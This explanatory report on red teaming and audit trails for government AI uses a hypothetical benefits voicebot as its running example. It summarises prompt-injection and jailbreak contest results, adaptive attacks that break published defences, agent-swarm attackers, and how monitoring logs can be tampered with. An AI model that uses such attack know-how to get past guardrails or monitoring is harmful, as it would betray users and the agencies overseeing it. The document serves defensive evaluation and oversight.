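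In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, urged the next administration to require independent red teaming of high-risk AI before agencies acquire it and throughout its use, and to publish reports where appropriate. It argued that government buying power can change suppliers' habits, and that systems need repeated tests because they keep changing. MITRE considers a system that has been red-teamed and repaired "safer" only in the areas that the testers investigated.

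MITRE's argument for independent red teaming is sound. However, its memo proposes that agencies start within six months and explicitly leaves out resources, which are the main practical obstacle.

Spring and Bawa offer a way to reduce the cost by treating red teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of the established software testing process, so an agency doesn't need to run two separate programmes. CISA already includes AI systems in the security assessments it offers, and the two officials report that partners have begun asking it to test language models.

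A US government test of an AI agent supports testing more than the model's answers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, combined conventional software flaws with a hijack of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The attack succeeded about half the time and, under certain conditions, let the attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team that tested only the model's answers would probably have missed this attack.

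The two positions are compatible. An agency could add AI attacks to its regular security test, as the GOV.UK Chat team did, and have someone independent carry them out. But security testers may not know when the voicebot has misquoted benefits law, so claims officers still have to take part.

Requiring testers to be independent of the project seems a reasonable minimum for every high-impact system. Testers from outside the agency are worth the extra cost when a system can make payments, change records or disclose sensitive data.

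### What exercises in Singapore and the United States found

IMDA's 2026 exercise shows how much the choice of language can affect results. More than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, in both English and a regional language. Everyone succeeded at least once in each language, but only six completed every task. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their goal.

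| Technique | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in how the system understands different languages | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual spellings, encodings or formats | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical or other legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

An English-only test would have badly understated the danger from unusual spellings and formats and overstated the danger from social appeals. In one case, testers extracted the secret with a generic question on the first attempt in Khmer, but needed 58 attempts in English. Agencies should not expect the same percentages from their own systems, because the organisers built weaknesses into the applications, one of which had no meaningful safeguards. The comparison between languages is more useful, since testers faced the same seven tasks in both.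 The benefits office should therefore include Spanish in its tests if it takes calls in Spanish.

IMDA also found that the same prompt could cause a data leak in one test and be refused in another. It therefore advises developers to repeat tests and not to treat a single refusal as evidence that a system is secure.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an earlier exercise on cultural bias, in which testers were asked to behave like ordinary users. In 2024, 54 experts from nine countries tested four models in person. They flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335. In 86% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to elicit the bias. In a follow-up, 308 online participants flagged 3,104 responses, and reviewers accepted 1,887.

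In both rounds, the reviewers rejected about 40% of what the testers had flagged. Bias is harder to define than a leaked password, and wrong or misleading benefits advice is similarly hard to define. An agency therefore needs written scoring rules and someone other than the tester to apply them. The counts cover only responses that testers had flagged, so they do not measure how often the models gave biased answers overall.

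The US defence department has tried crowdsourcing as well. Its Chief Digital and AI Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that also helped run Singapore's 2024 exercise, to test three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025) reports that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts took part, using fictional patients. They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to demographics.

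The testers were well chosen, since a clinician can spot a dangerous omission in a summary that a security expert would miss. But the department declined to name the models and disclosed few details of the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 800 were serious or how many attempts they took. The exercise is also meant to produce test datasets for judging future products and a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises, and these by-products may prove more valuable.

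The office had already run an exercise in spring 2024 that paid testers for what they found, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. But a pilot does not create a requirement to test later systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls on the department to set up a formal programme that includes red teaming before deployment.

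### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular system at a particular time. These events should trigger a new test:

- an update to the model, including one that the supplier makes
- a change to the system's standing instructions, filters or sources of information
- a new tool or a wider permission
- a new group of users, or a new language
- an incident, or news of an attack method that might work on the system

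The size of the new test should depend on the change. After a routine update, the agency can replay its recorded attacks and its questions with known answers, and software can do much of this overnight. If the voicebot gains the ability to change a claimant's bank details, the agency should go back to the first step, because the likely attackers and harms are different.

The agency also needs a fixed date for the next test, in case the supplier changes something without telling it. The yearly minimum that OMB dropped in 2025 served this purpose.

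GOV.UK Chat shows how quickly a tested system can change. The public record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, dates from October 2025 and covers a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users, in which the assistant ran on a named version of Anthropic's Claude. By May 2026 the team was opening the assistant to everyone who uses the government's app, evaluating newer models and experimenting with agents. Under the list above, the wider access already requires a new test, and a new model or an agent would require another.

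### What the report must contain

The test report has to let someone who was not there judge what the testers did, and let the agency repeat it. At a minimum it should contain:

- the system's version, settings, tools and permissions, and whether the testers attacked the live service or a copy
- who tested it, when, with what access, and their relationship to the project
- the attackers, harms and attack classes considered, with reasons for leaving any out
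- the definition of success, and the number of attempts and successes for each attack
- for each successful attack, the input, the response, the severity and whether the agency's own monitoring noticed it
- the results of the tests with ordinary questions
- the fixes and the results of retesting
- the remaining risks, the official who accepted them and the events that will trigger another test

Most of these items appear in J-AISI's guide. The guide also recommends that testers document high-risk attacks they decided not to run, for example because of legal or ethical concerns. Otherwise the official who signs might assume that the system had withstood those attacks.

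MITRE wants agencies to publish red-team reports where appropriate, while J-AISI wants them strictly protected because they can help attackers. Agencies can largely satisfy both by publishing the scope, attack counts and remaining risks, while withholding working attacks and unfixed flaws. DSIT partly does this for GOV.UK Chat. It reports that jailbreak tests by the AI Security Institute and in a separate security check found the assistant resilient overall, though some attempts might still succeed. It does not state how many attacks the testers tried, so readers cannot judge how thorough the tests were.

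## How much can a red-team result prove?

A red-team test can prove that a system has a flaw, but not that it has none. If a tester gets a benefits office's voicebot to read out a stranger's claim, the recording proves the flaw exists. If 300 attempts all fail, the office learns less than most people would guess about how often such attempts would succeed.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that every test call has the same unknown chance, p, of making the voicebot leak a claim, and that no call affects another. A single call passes with probability 1 − p, so n calls all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

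p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean calls the exact limit is 0.99%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time. It cannot say that they never succeed, because almost 100 leaks in 10,000 such calls would be consistent with the test.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to 392 attempts at 1% and gets 98%.

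| Clean test attempts | Highest success rate the test cannot rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

After 100 clean test calls, the office cannot rule out that a fraudster who makes 100 similar calls has a 95% chance of getting through. The same is true whenever the fraudster makes as many calls as the testers did. Scoring mistakes weaken the evidence further. If the scorer misses half of all leaks, 300 clean results support only the claim that the leak rate is below about 2%.

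### Attackers who learn

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If instead one attack in a hundred always works on the voicebot and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but a fraudster who knows the right attack needs only one call, while one who keeps repeating a useless attack will never get in. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose what to try next, so the average is a poor guide to how long the attacker will take to get in.

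In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 945 contests across 21 simulated tasks. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time, like a voicebot that treats every call as new. Attackers beat the three defenders in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests on the first attempt, and in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% within 15 attempts.

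Repetition alone could explain most of that rise. All 315 first attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be nearly 1%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 13% of the time. A smaller follow-up is better evidence of learning. In three of the tasks, attackers limited to 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not.

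Memory helps defenders too. In another comparison, Jain and colleagues found that attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started fresh each time, but 17 of 54 against one that remembered earlier attempts. The benefits office could try something similar by linking repeated calls from one number, though a determined fraudster can change numbers.

Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks can fail against attacks that adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using whichever method seemed most likely to work against each. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model focused on the request. Known attacks succeeded against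 it in as few as 1% of cases, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded in more than 95%.

This doesn't mean an ordinary fraudster would have a 90% chance of success. The researchers were testing whether a strong attacker could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. They allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filters' confidence scores.

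Not every defence fails. Progent works from outside the language model, mostly by applying fixed rules to what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that Progent's developers designed adaptive attacks against it and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. After the 12 failures, developers' own figures deserve some suspicion. But limits outside the model have an advantage regardless of those figures, because a voicebot without permission to change bank details cannot change them, whatever a caller says to it.

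### Public competitions

The largest tests so far have been open contests with prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held that March and April. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built with 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. They produced more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules, and every model failed on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. If an agency's system reads letters or web pages, testing only the chat window would miss the more dangerous route.

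In a later contest that focused on hidden instructions, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants had not run out of working attacks when the contest closed.

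Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% average combines 13 scenarios in which it failed with 24 in which it held, so the figure describes neither group well. Contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, each attempt was a single message, so they could not wear an agent down over a long exchange.

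When Dziemian and colleagues reran a saved set of successful attacks, those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Sharing attacks can therefore help agencies even when they use different suppliers.

It is less clear whether people or machines make better attackers. In a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues found that human contestants collectively beat every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites the opposite pattern, with success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones across 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges. The two comparisons measure different things, because in the first a crowd of 500, far more testers than a benefits office will have, succeeds if any one member does.

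The newest evidence favours automated red teaming. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that by autumn 2026, attacks saved from Dziemian and colleagues' contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built an attacker from teams of AI agents that propose attacks, see how the target responds and share notes. In tests on 100 simulated tasks, the strongest versions got even the most robust models to follow hidden instructions. Every target became easier to beat as the attacker became more capable.

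The hidden instructions in these tasks were harmless but irrelevant, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor, and a model might resist harmful ones better. The Gemini models also ran without the protections that normally surround them, so the findings apply more to models than to finished products. But they suggest that a test result can go out of date as attackers improve, even when neither the agency nor the supplier changes anything.

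### The tester's tools and instructions

A red-team test that finds no problems can also mean that the testers were not very good. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested four automated red-teaming tools on 46 attack scenarios in ten working applications, including a banking assistant and an email agent. They ran each tool three times per scenario and checked the application's records to see whether an attack had really succeeded. Success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, even though the applications used fairly small, older models.

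Each tool broke 12 to 15 scenarios, and together they broke 18. An agency that bought only one would have missed three to six weaknesses that another tool found. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 28 are secure. No tool broke either banking scenario, for example, but Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result does not prove the agent is safe.

Red-team results depend partly on how the testers' instructions are worded. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then simulated 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only the instructions to an AI attacker. The choice of instructions accounted for nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of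 the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the overall finding, because both were part of the five templates the researchers adapted. The attackers were also machines, and people may respond differently. Still, the attackers' brief doesn't have to include the strict definition of success that scorers need. The agency should also keep the brief, because without it a later reader cannot tell whether the voicebot resisted requests for strangers' addresses or nobody thought to ask for them.

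### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

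1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Some forbidden prompts are therefore beyond the reach of every program that short.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about one such prompt. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
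4. This program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. For a large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print.
5. This is a contradiction, so there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

This version assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers real systems, which cap prompt length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrail rules than possible harmful prompts, and that the system has every program that can output a string up to the cap.

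In the formal result, the truth that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but this needs a further argument. A guardrail that refused every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would make the system useless. The experiments with adaptive attackers are better evidence that practical guardrails fail.

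Even if the headline claim is right, it gives no failure rate and no method for finding a successful prompt. It doesn't show that anyone could break a particular voicebot in a realistic number of calls, or that strengthening the voicebot is pointless. NIST itself concludes that the practical response is to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

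### Does red teaming give false assurance?

Critics of red teaming can use most of this evidence to argue that an agency may run a weak test, find nothing and launch with more confidence than it had before. Nasr and colleagues warn that success against a fixed set of attacks provides "only a false sense of security", and that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break. Comparisons can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published claim that one attack method, with a success rate of 89%, was better than another with 31%. For the first rate, a prompt counted as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second was based on only one response per prompt.

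These are strong objections to using red teaming to certify a system, but they don't apply to its older purpose of finding faults. Even one confirmed leak from an unrepresentative test is useful, because somebody can fix it. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. In two scenarios that relied on fake authority, they fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 contests each to none. In a scenario about leaking a password, they stayed at 18 out of 45, so the testers also learned where the fix did not work.

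Claims about fixes need the same caution as claims about clean systems. No successes in 45 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. A recorded attack may also fail on replay by chance. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks against the same unchanged model, only 67% worked again. If the benefits office replays an attack once after a repair and it fails, the attack may have had about a one-in-three chance of failing even without the repair. The office should replay each attack several times before it marks the flaw as fixed.

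### What a minimum can reasonably ask for

A pass mark set by a central body, such as an attack success rate below 1%, can favour an office with weaker evidence. Suppose one office makes 20 attempts on its voicebot and none succeeds, while another makes 2,000 and five succeed. The first reports 0% and the second 0.25%. But even if every attempt was independent, the first office can rule out only rates above about 14%, while the second can rule out rates above about 0.5%. The second office has also found five faults to repair.

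A pass mark is also easy to game. If three of 100 well-chosen attacks on an office's system succeed, the attack success rate is 3% and the office fails. If it adds 400 old attacks that no longer work on anything, the rate drops to 0.6% and the office passes, even though the same three vulnerabilities remain.

It would be better to require agencies to set and report a budget for testing effort. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, describes how the company Gray Swan attacked the model with an automated agent that had up to 200 attempts per scenario. Either a language model with a written rubric or a fixed check of the outcome determined whether each attempt had succeeded. These details help a reader judge how hard the testers tried. An agency should report the attempt counts and the definition of success, along with the hours its human testers spent, the tools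 they used and the instructions they followed. As with working attacks, the published version can omit the exact instructions if the central body gets them.

Agencies should also report a confidence limit next to each rate and say what counts as one trial. For adaptive attackers, it makes sense to count a whole campaign as one trial, rather than each attempt. In a campaign, one tester or automated attacker might get 200 attempts at one goal and be free to learn from every reply. If 30 independent campaigns fail, the agency can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of similar campaigns would succeed. Presenting the same result as 6,000 failed attempts would overstate what the agency knows. The 10% limit also doesn't apply to attackers more capable than those in the test.

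For that reason, some repeat tests should use newer attackers, not just the recorded attacks. Machine time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the four tools that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged between 68 and 133 seconds per run. Preparing a safe copy of the system and checking the results take more work.

A central body can still set a firm condition for launch if a test can show whether it has been met. For example, it could forbid an agency to open the phone line while a known, repeatable attack makes the voicebot disclose a stranger's claim. The agency can check that condition by replaying the attack, but no number of test calls without a leak would let it certify that the voicebot cannot leak.

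## What must an audit trail record?

An audit trail for government AI should record what the system received, which version handled it, what it looked up, what it did, and what people did with the result. US civilian agencies already have a binding rule on logs, but it is meant to catch intruders and leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to check an AI decision.

### The US logging rule

The rule is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (22 May 2026). It replaced a 2021 memorandum that required agencies to keep more data than most could afford. It applies to every information system that a civilian agency runs or has another organisation run for it, so it covers the benefits office's voicebot even if a supplier hosts it.

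Agencies must collect logs that support 11 activities:

- identifying the account behind each operation
- tracing network connections
- finding which data someone read, changed or destroyed
- spotting changes in access rights
- spotting changes in equipment
- following up suspicious activity that security tools flag
- searching for known signs of a break-in
- searching for unusual behaviour by systems or users
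- working out how much data an incident affected, and of what kind
- working out how an attacker got in and moved around
- sending automatic alerts about all of the above

Every log also needs accurate timestamps from a clock that the agency synchronises to a traceable time source. If the phone system's clock runs two minutes ahead of the claims database's, a reviewer may match a caller to the wrong claim.

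OMB distinguishes between searchable logs, which staff can use immediately, and retrievable logs, which staff may first have to restore from an archive. It also rates each system from Level 0 to Level 4 on five elements, including retention, and the lowest of the five scores becomes the overall level. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of the release of CISA's logging architecture. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates the release to 20 August 2026, so the deadline is 6 July 2027.

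The memorandum sets out its minimum baseline in Appendix B and its maturity levels in Appendix C, and their retention figures contradict each other:

| Requirement | Searchable for | Retrievable for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for all agencies | 6 months | 12 months |
| Level 1 | Not stated | 6 months |
| Level 2 | Not stated | 12 months |
| Level 3, the level agencies must reach | 3 months | 12 months |
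| Level 4 | 6 months | 12 months |

Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* gives six months as the federal baseline. But agencies report their progress by level, and one that keeps logs searchable for only three months can truthfully report Level 3 on retention. Agencies would be wise to follow the six-month baseline until OMB corrects one of the two figures.

### What a security log leaves out

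M-26-14 discusses AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but not as a source of decisions that somebody may need to review. In the earlier example, a voicebot tells a veteran that he has ninety days to appeal when he has sixty. A log that satisfies the memorandum would show that the voicebot's account read his claim at 10.14 from a familiar network address, which would not trigger an alert because nobody had broken in. The log need not contain the answer, the model version, the guidance behind the answer or the name of the clerk who closed the case.

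CISA's architecture comes closer, but only for AI that helps security teams sort alerts. According to Help Net Security, CISA tells agencies to treat the output of such AI as derived data, keep the link to the original record, and store enough detail for "review, reproduction, and challenge of the result". A person who loses a benefit because of an AI system's output needs the same records to have the decision reviewed or to challenge it.

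Canada asks departments more relevant questions in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that sets a system's risk level. One is whether the audit trail identifies precisely which version of the system supported each decision. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists others: whether the trail captures every recommendation, shows who the authorised decision-maker is and records changes to the system, and whether the department logs cases in which staff overrode the system.

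A department may answer no to the audit trail questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers count towards a mitigation score with a maximum of 75 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score, so it can lack part of an audit trail and still get the full reduction if it does well elsewhere. A minimum standard would have to turn the questions into required fields.

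### A minimum record

The table gives a minimum record for one interaction, with a sample entry for a call to the voicebot. It draws on the Canadian questions and two research proposals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers AI agents that use tools. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers a system from its development to its daily use.

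| Field | What to keep | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person who made the request and the account the AI used | Claimant 48213, identity check passed; account voicebot-02 |
| Time | Start and end, from a synchronised clock | 12 March 2026, 10:14:07 to 10:14:19, UTC−4 |
| Model and version | The supplier's exact version, not just the product name | Model A, release 4.1.7 |
| Configuration | A reference to the saved instructions, settings, filters and permissions | Configuration 37 |
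| Input | What the model received, with a link to the original | "How long do I have to appeal?"; recording 88120 |
| Retrieved sources | Each document's name, version and hash, a short digital fingerprint | Appeals guide, version 12, section 4; hash 9f3c… |
| Tool calls | The tool, the exact request and the result, including refusals and errors | Claims database, read claim 48213; decision letter dated 2 March |
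| Output | What the system said or produced | "You have ninety days from the date of your letter." |
| Human action | Who saw the output, and whether they accepted, changed or overrode it | Clerk 0417 opened the call summary at 10:31 and changed nothing |
| Final decision | The outcome and the official responsible, or "none" | Enquiry closed by clerk 0417 at 10:32; no decision on the claim |

A reviewer can use this record to narrow down what went wrong. If version 12 of the appeals guide gives the limit as sixty days, the guide was right and the model introduced the error. If the guide says ninety, the office must correct it, and every caller who has asked about appeals since version 12 came out may have heard the wrong answer.

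The logged input must include a link to the call recording because the language model receives only text from a speech recogniser, which may have turned "fifteen" into "fifty". A reviewer with only the transcript could blame the caller or the model for the recogniser's mistake.

The configuration field holds only a reference to a second log, which records changes to the system, because copying several pages of instructions into every record would waste space. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the second log include approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance, each with the name of the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. Without this log, the reviewer would know that configuration 37 was live on 12 March, but not that someone had switched off a filter the day before without permission.

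For each tool call, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues records what the agent proposed, which checks the proposal passed, what actually ran and what changed. These can differ, as when an agent proposes a $5,000 payment, a rule caps it at $500, and the bank then rejects it. The design also records which agent delegated a task to which, and whether an action took place in a test system or the live one. That last detail would have been the most important one in the log when an Anthropic model filed visa applications by mistake.

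The human-action field should record acceptances and how long each took, as well as overrides. If clerks accept 99% of the AI's suggestions within five seconds of opening them, human oversight is probably only nominal, and a log of overrides alone would not show this. Where a person must approve an action in advance, Bindschaedler and colleagues also record the exact text that the approver saw. The wording matters because an official who clicked "yes" on "Update record?" did not knowingly approve a change of bank account.

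Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one relevant safety check. A keyword search of an ordinary text log returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search of the proper field returned only the right one. They planted the incident and chose the searches themselves, so real investigations will be messier, but separate fields would still help an auditor with 50,000 calls to examine.

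### Showing that nobody has altered the log

An agency that has made an embarrassing mistake may be tempted to edit its records, and so may an intruder. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Each record, r_i, gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

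h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If someone changes "ninety" to "sixty" in record 500, an auditor who recalculates h_500 will get a different value from the stored one. If they also replace the stored h_500, h_501 will no longer match, because the auditor calculates it from h_500. To hide the change, they have to replace every later hash too.

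Anyone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite it. A computer can recalculate the hashes for a day's calls in less than a minute, and the new chain will be consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a working system of this kind, acknowledges that an auditor can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with an anchor, a copy of a recent hash that the agency cannot change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well a hash chain detects tampering by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected every change in the order of events. It also detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, but missed them at the last event because no later event depended on it. It detected none of the forks, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. When the researchers also published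 hashes of whole batches of events outside the system, every case was detected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published the hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. That suits two organisations that don't trust each other and haven't agreed on an auditor. They accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. A government agency usually has one already, such as an inspector general or a national audit office, and could send that body the latest hash every hour instead.

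The interval between anchors matters because records logged since the last anchor can still be rewritten. For a voicebot that handles 50,000 calls spread evenly over the day, an hourly anchor leaves at most about 2,100 calls exposed, while a daily anchor leaves up to 50,000. M-26-14 requires agencies at Level 3 to hash their logs regularly, but it does not require them to link the hashes or send them elsewhere. An agency that stores its hashes next to its logs gains little protection against tampering by its own administrators.

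Even a well-anchored chain proves only that nobody has changed the log since the anchor. It can't detect a record that was false from the start, or an action the agent took through a route that nobody was recording. An independent count helps reveal missing records. If the telephone company's bill shows 50,000 calls and the audit trail contains 49,200, the office needs to account for the other 800.

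### Storage

At 20 KB per interaction, roughly ten pages of plain text, a voicebot with 50,000 interactions a day produces:

50,000 × 20 KB = 1,000,000 KB = 1 GB a day

That is 365 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The hashes add 32 bytes per record, or 1.6 MB a day. Delay is not a problem either, since the full system Bindschaedler and colleagues built typically added about 48 millionths of a second per event.

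Storage costs rise when agencies keep more than text. A five-minute call at ordinary telephone quality takes about 2.4 MB, so recording 50,000 calls a day would take 120 GB, 120 times as much as the text. An agent that makes 200 tool calls per task, at 20 KB each, would produce 4 MB per task. A minimum standard should therefore set separate retention periods for the text record and for recordings and other large files. Retrieved documents need much less space, because the agency can keep one copy of each version and store only its hash in each record.

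A bigger practical risk is that nobody turns logging on. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells customers to turn on logging of prompts, responses and agents' use of plug-ins. It recommends keeping these logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, with longer-term storage set separately. An agency that chose 90 days would have searchable records for only half the period in OMB's baseline.

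### How long to keep the records

The veteran who relied on the wrong deadline may not discover the mistake until the office rejects his appeal, and he may then need months to find a lawyer. How long records are kept should depend on how long people have to challenge a decision, but the retention periods in security rules are unrelated to it.

Under the EU AI Act, the logs of high-risk systems must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. They must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act prescribes particular fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, so it sets none for a benefits system. Remote identification logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input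 that produced a match and who verified the result.

The European Commission proposed an amendment in 2025 to postpone these duties, and it is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems such as those that assess benefits. Public bodies may have longer. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendment passed, gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use.

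US public-records law could fill the gap, but current guidance fills only part of it. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from August 2026, tells agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, shares it, brings it into its own systems or otherwise uses it for official business. An audit trail that stays inside an AI system is not necessarily a record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. Agencies can dispose of non-record material without the approval they would need for records.

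An agency could therefore lawfully delete the log of a call before anyone realises that the call matters. The National Archives had office work in mind, since its memo lists five common uses: research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. But a lawyer could argue that the logs of a voicebot that advises claimants are worth preserving from the start, because they document the agency's dealings with the public and protect people's legal rights. A central rule should settle that question so that it isn't left to each agency.

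Drafts present a similar problem. The memo lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. If an AI system drafts a refusal letter and an official signs the final version, the draft could fall into that category. Yet only the draft can show whether the official changed anything. By contrast, according to a summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, a California law requires police forces to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the official report, along with an audit trail of who used the AI and any footage involved. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed the law on 10 October 2025. The same retention rule would suit any letter that refuses, reduces or ends a benefit.

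### Privacy and secrecy

A full audit trail of the voicebot would hold medical details, addresses and bank accounts together. It would be at least as attractive to a thief as the claims database, so the agency has to limit what the trail records and who can read it.

One solution is to keep two stores. The main log contains the time, version, account and similar details, along with a hash of the sensitive content. The content is encrypted in a separate store with tighter access controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three calls can receive only the three keys needed to read them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging the auditors' access too, so that someone can check who viewed which records.

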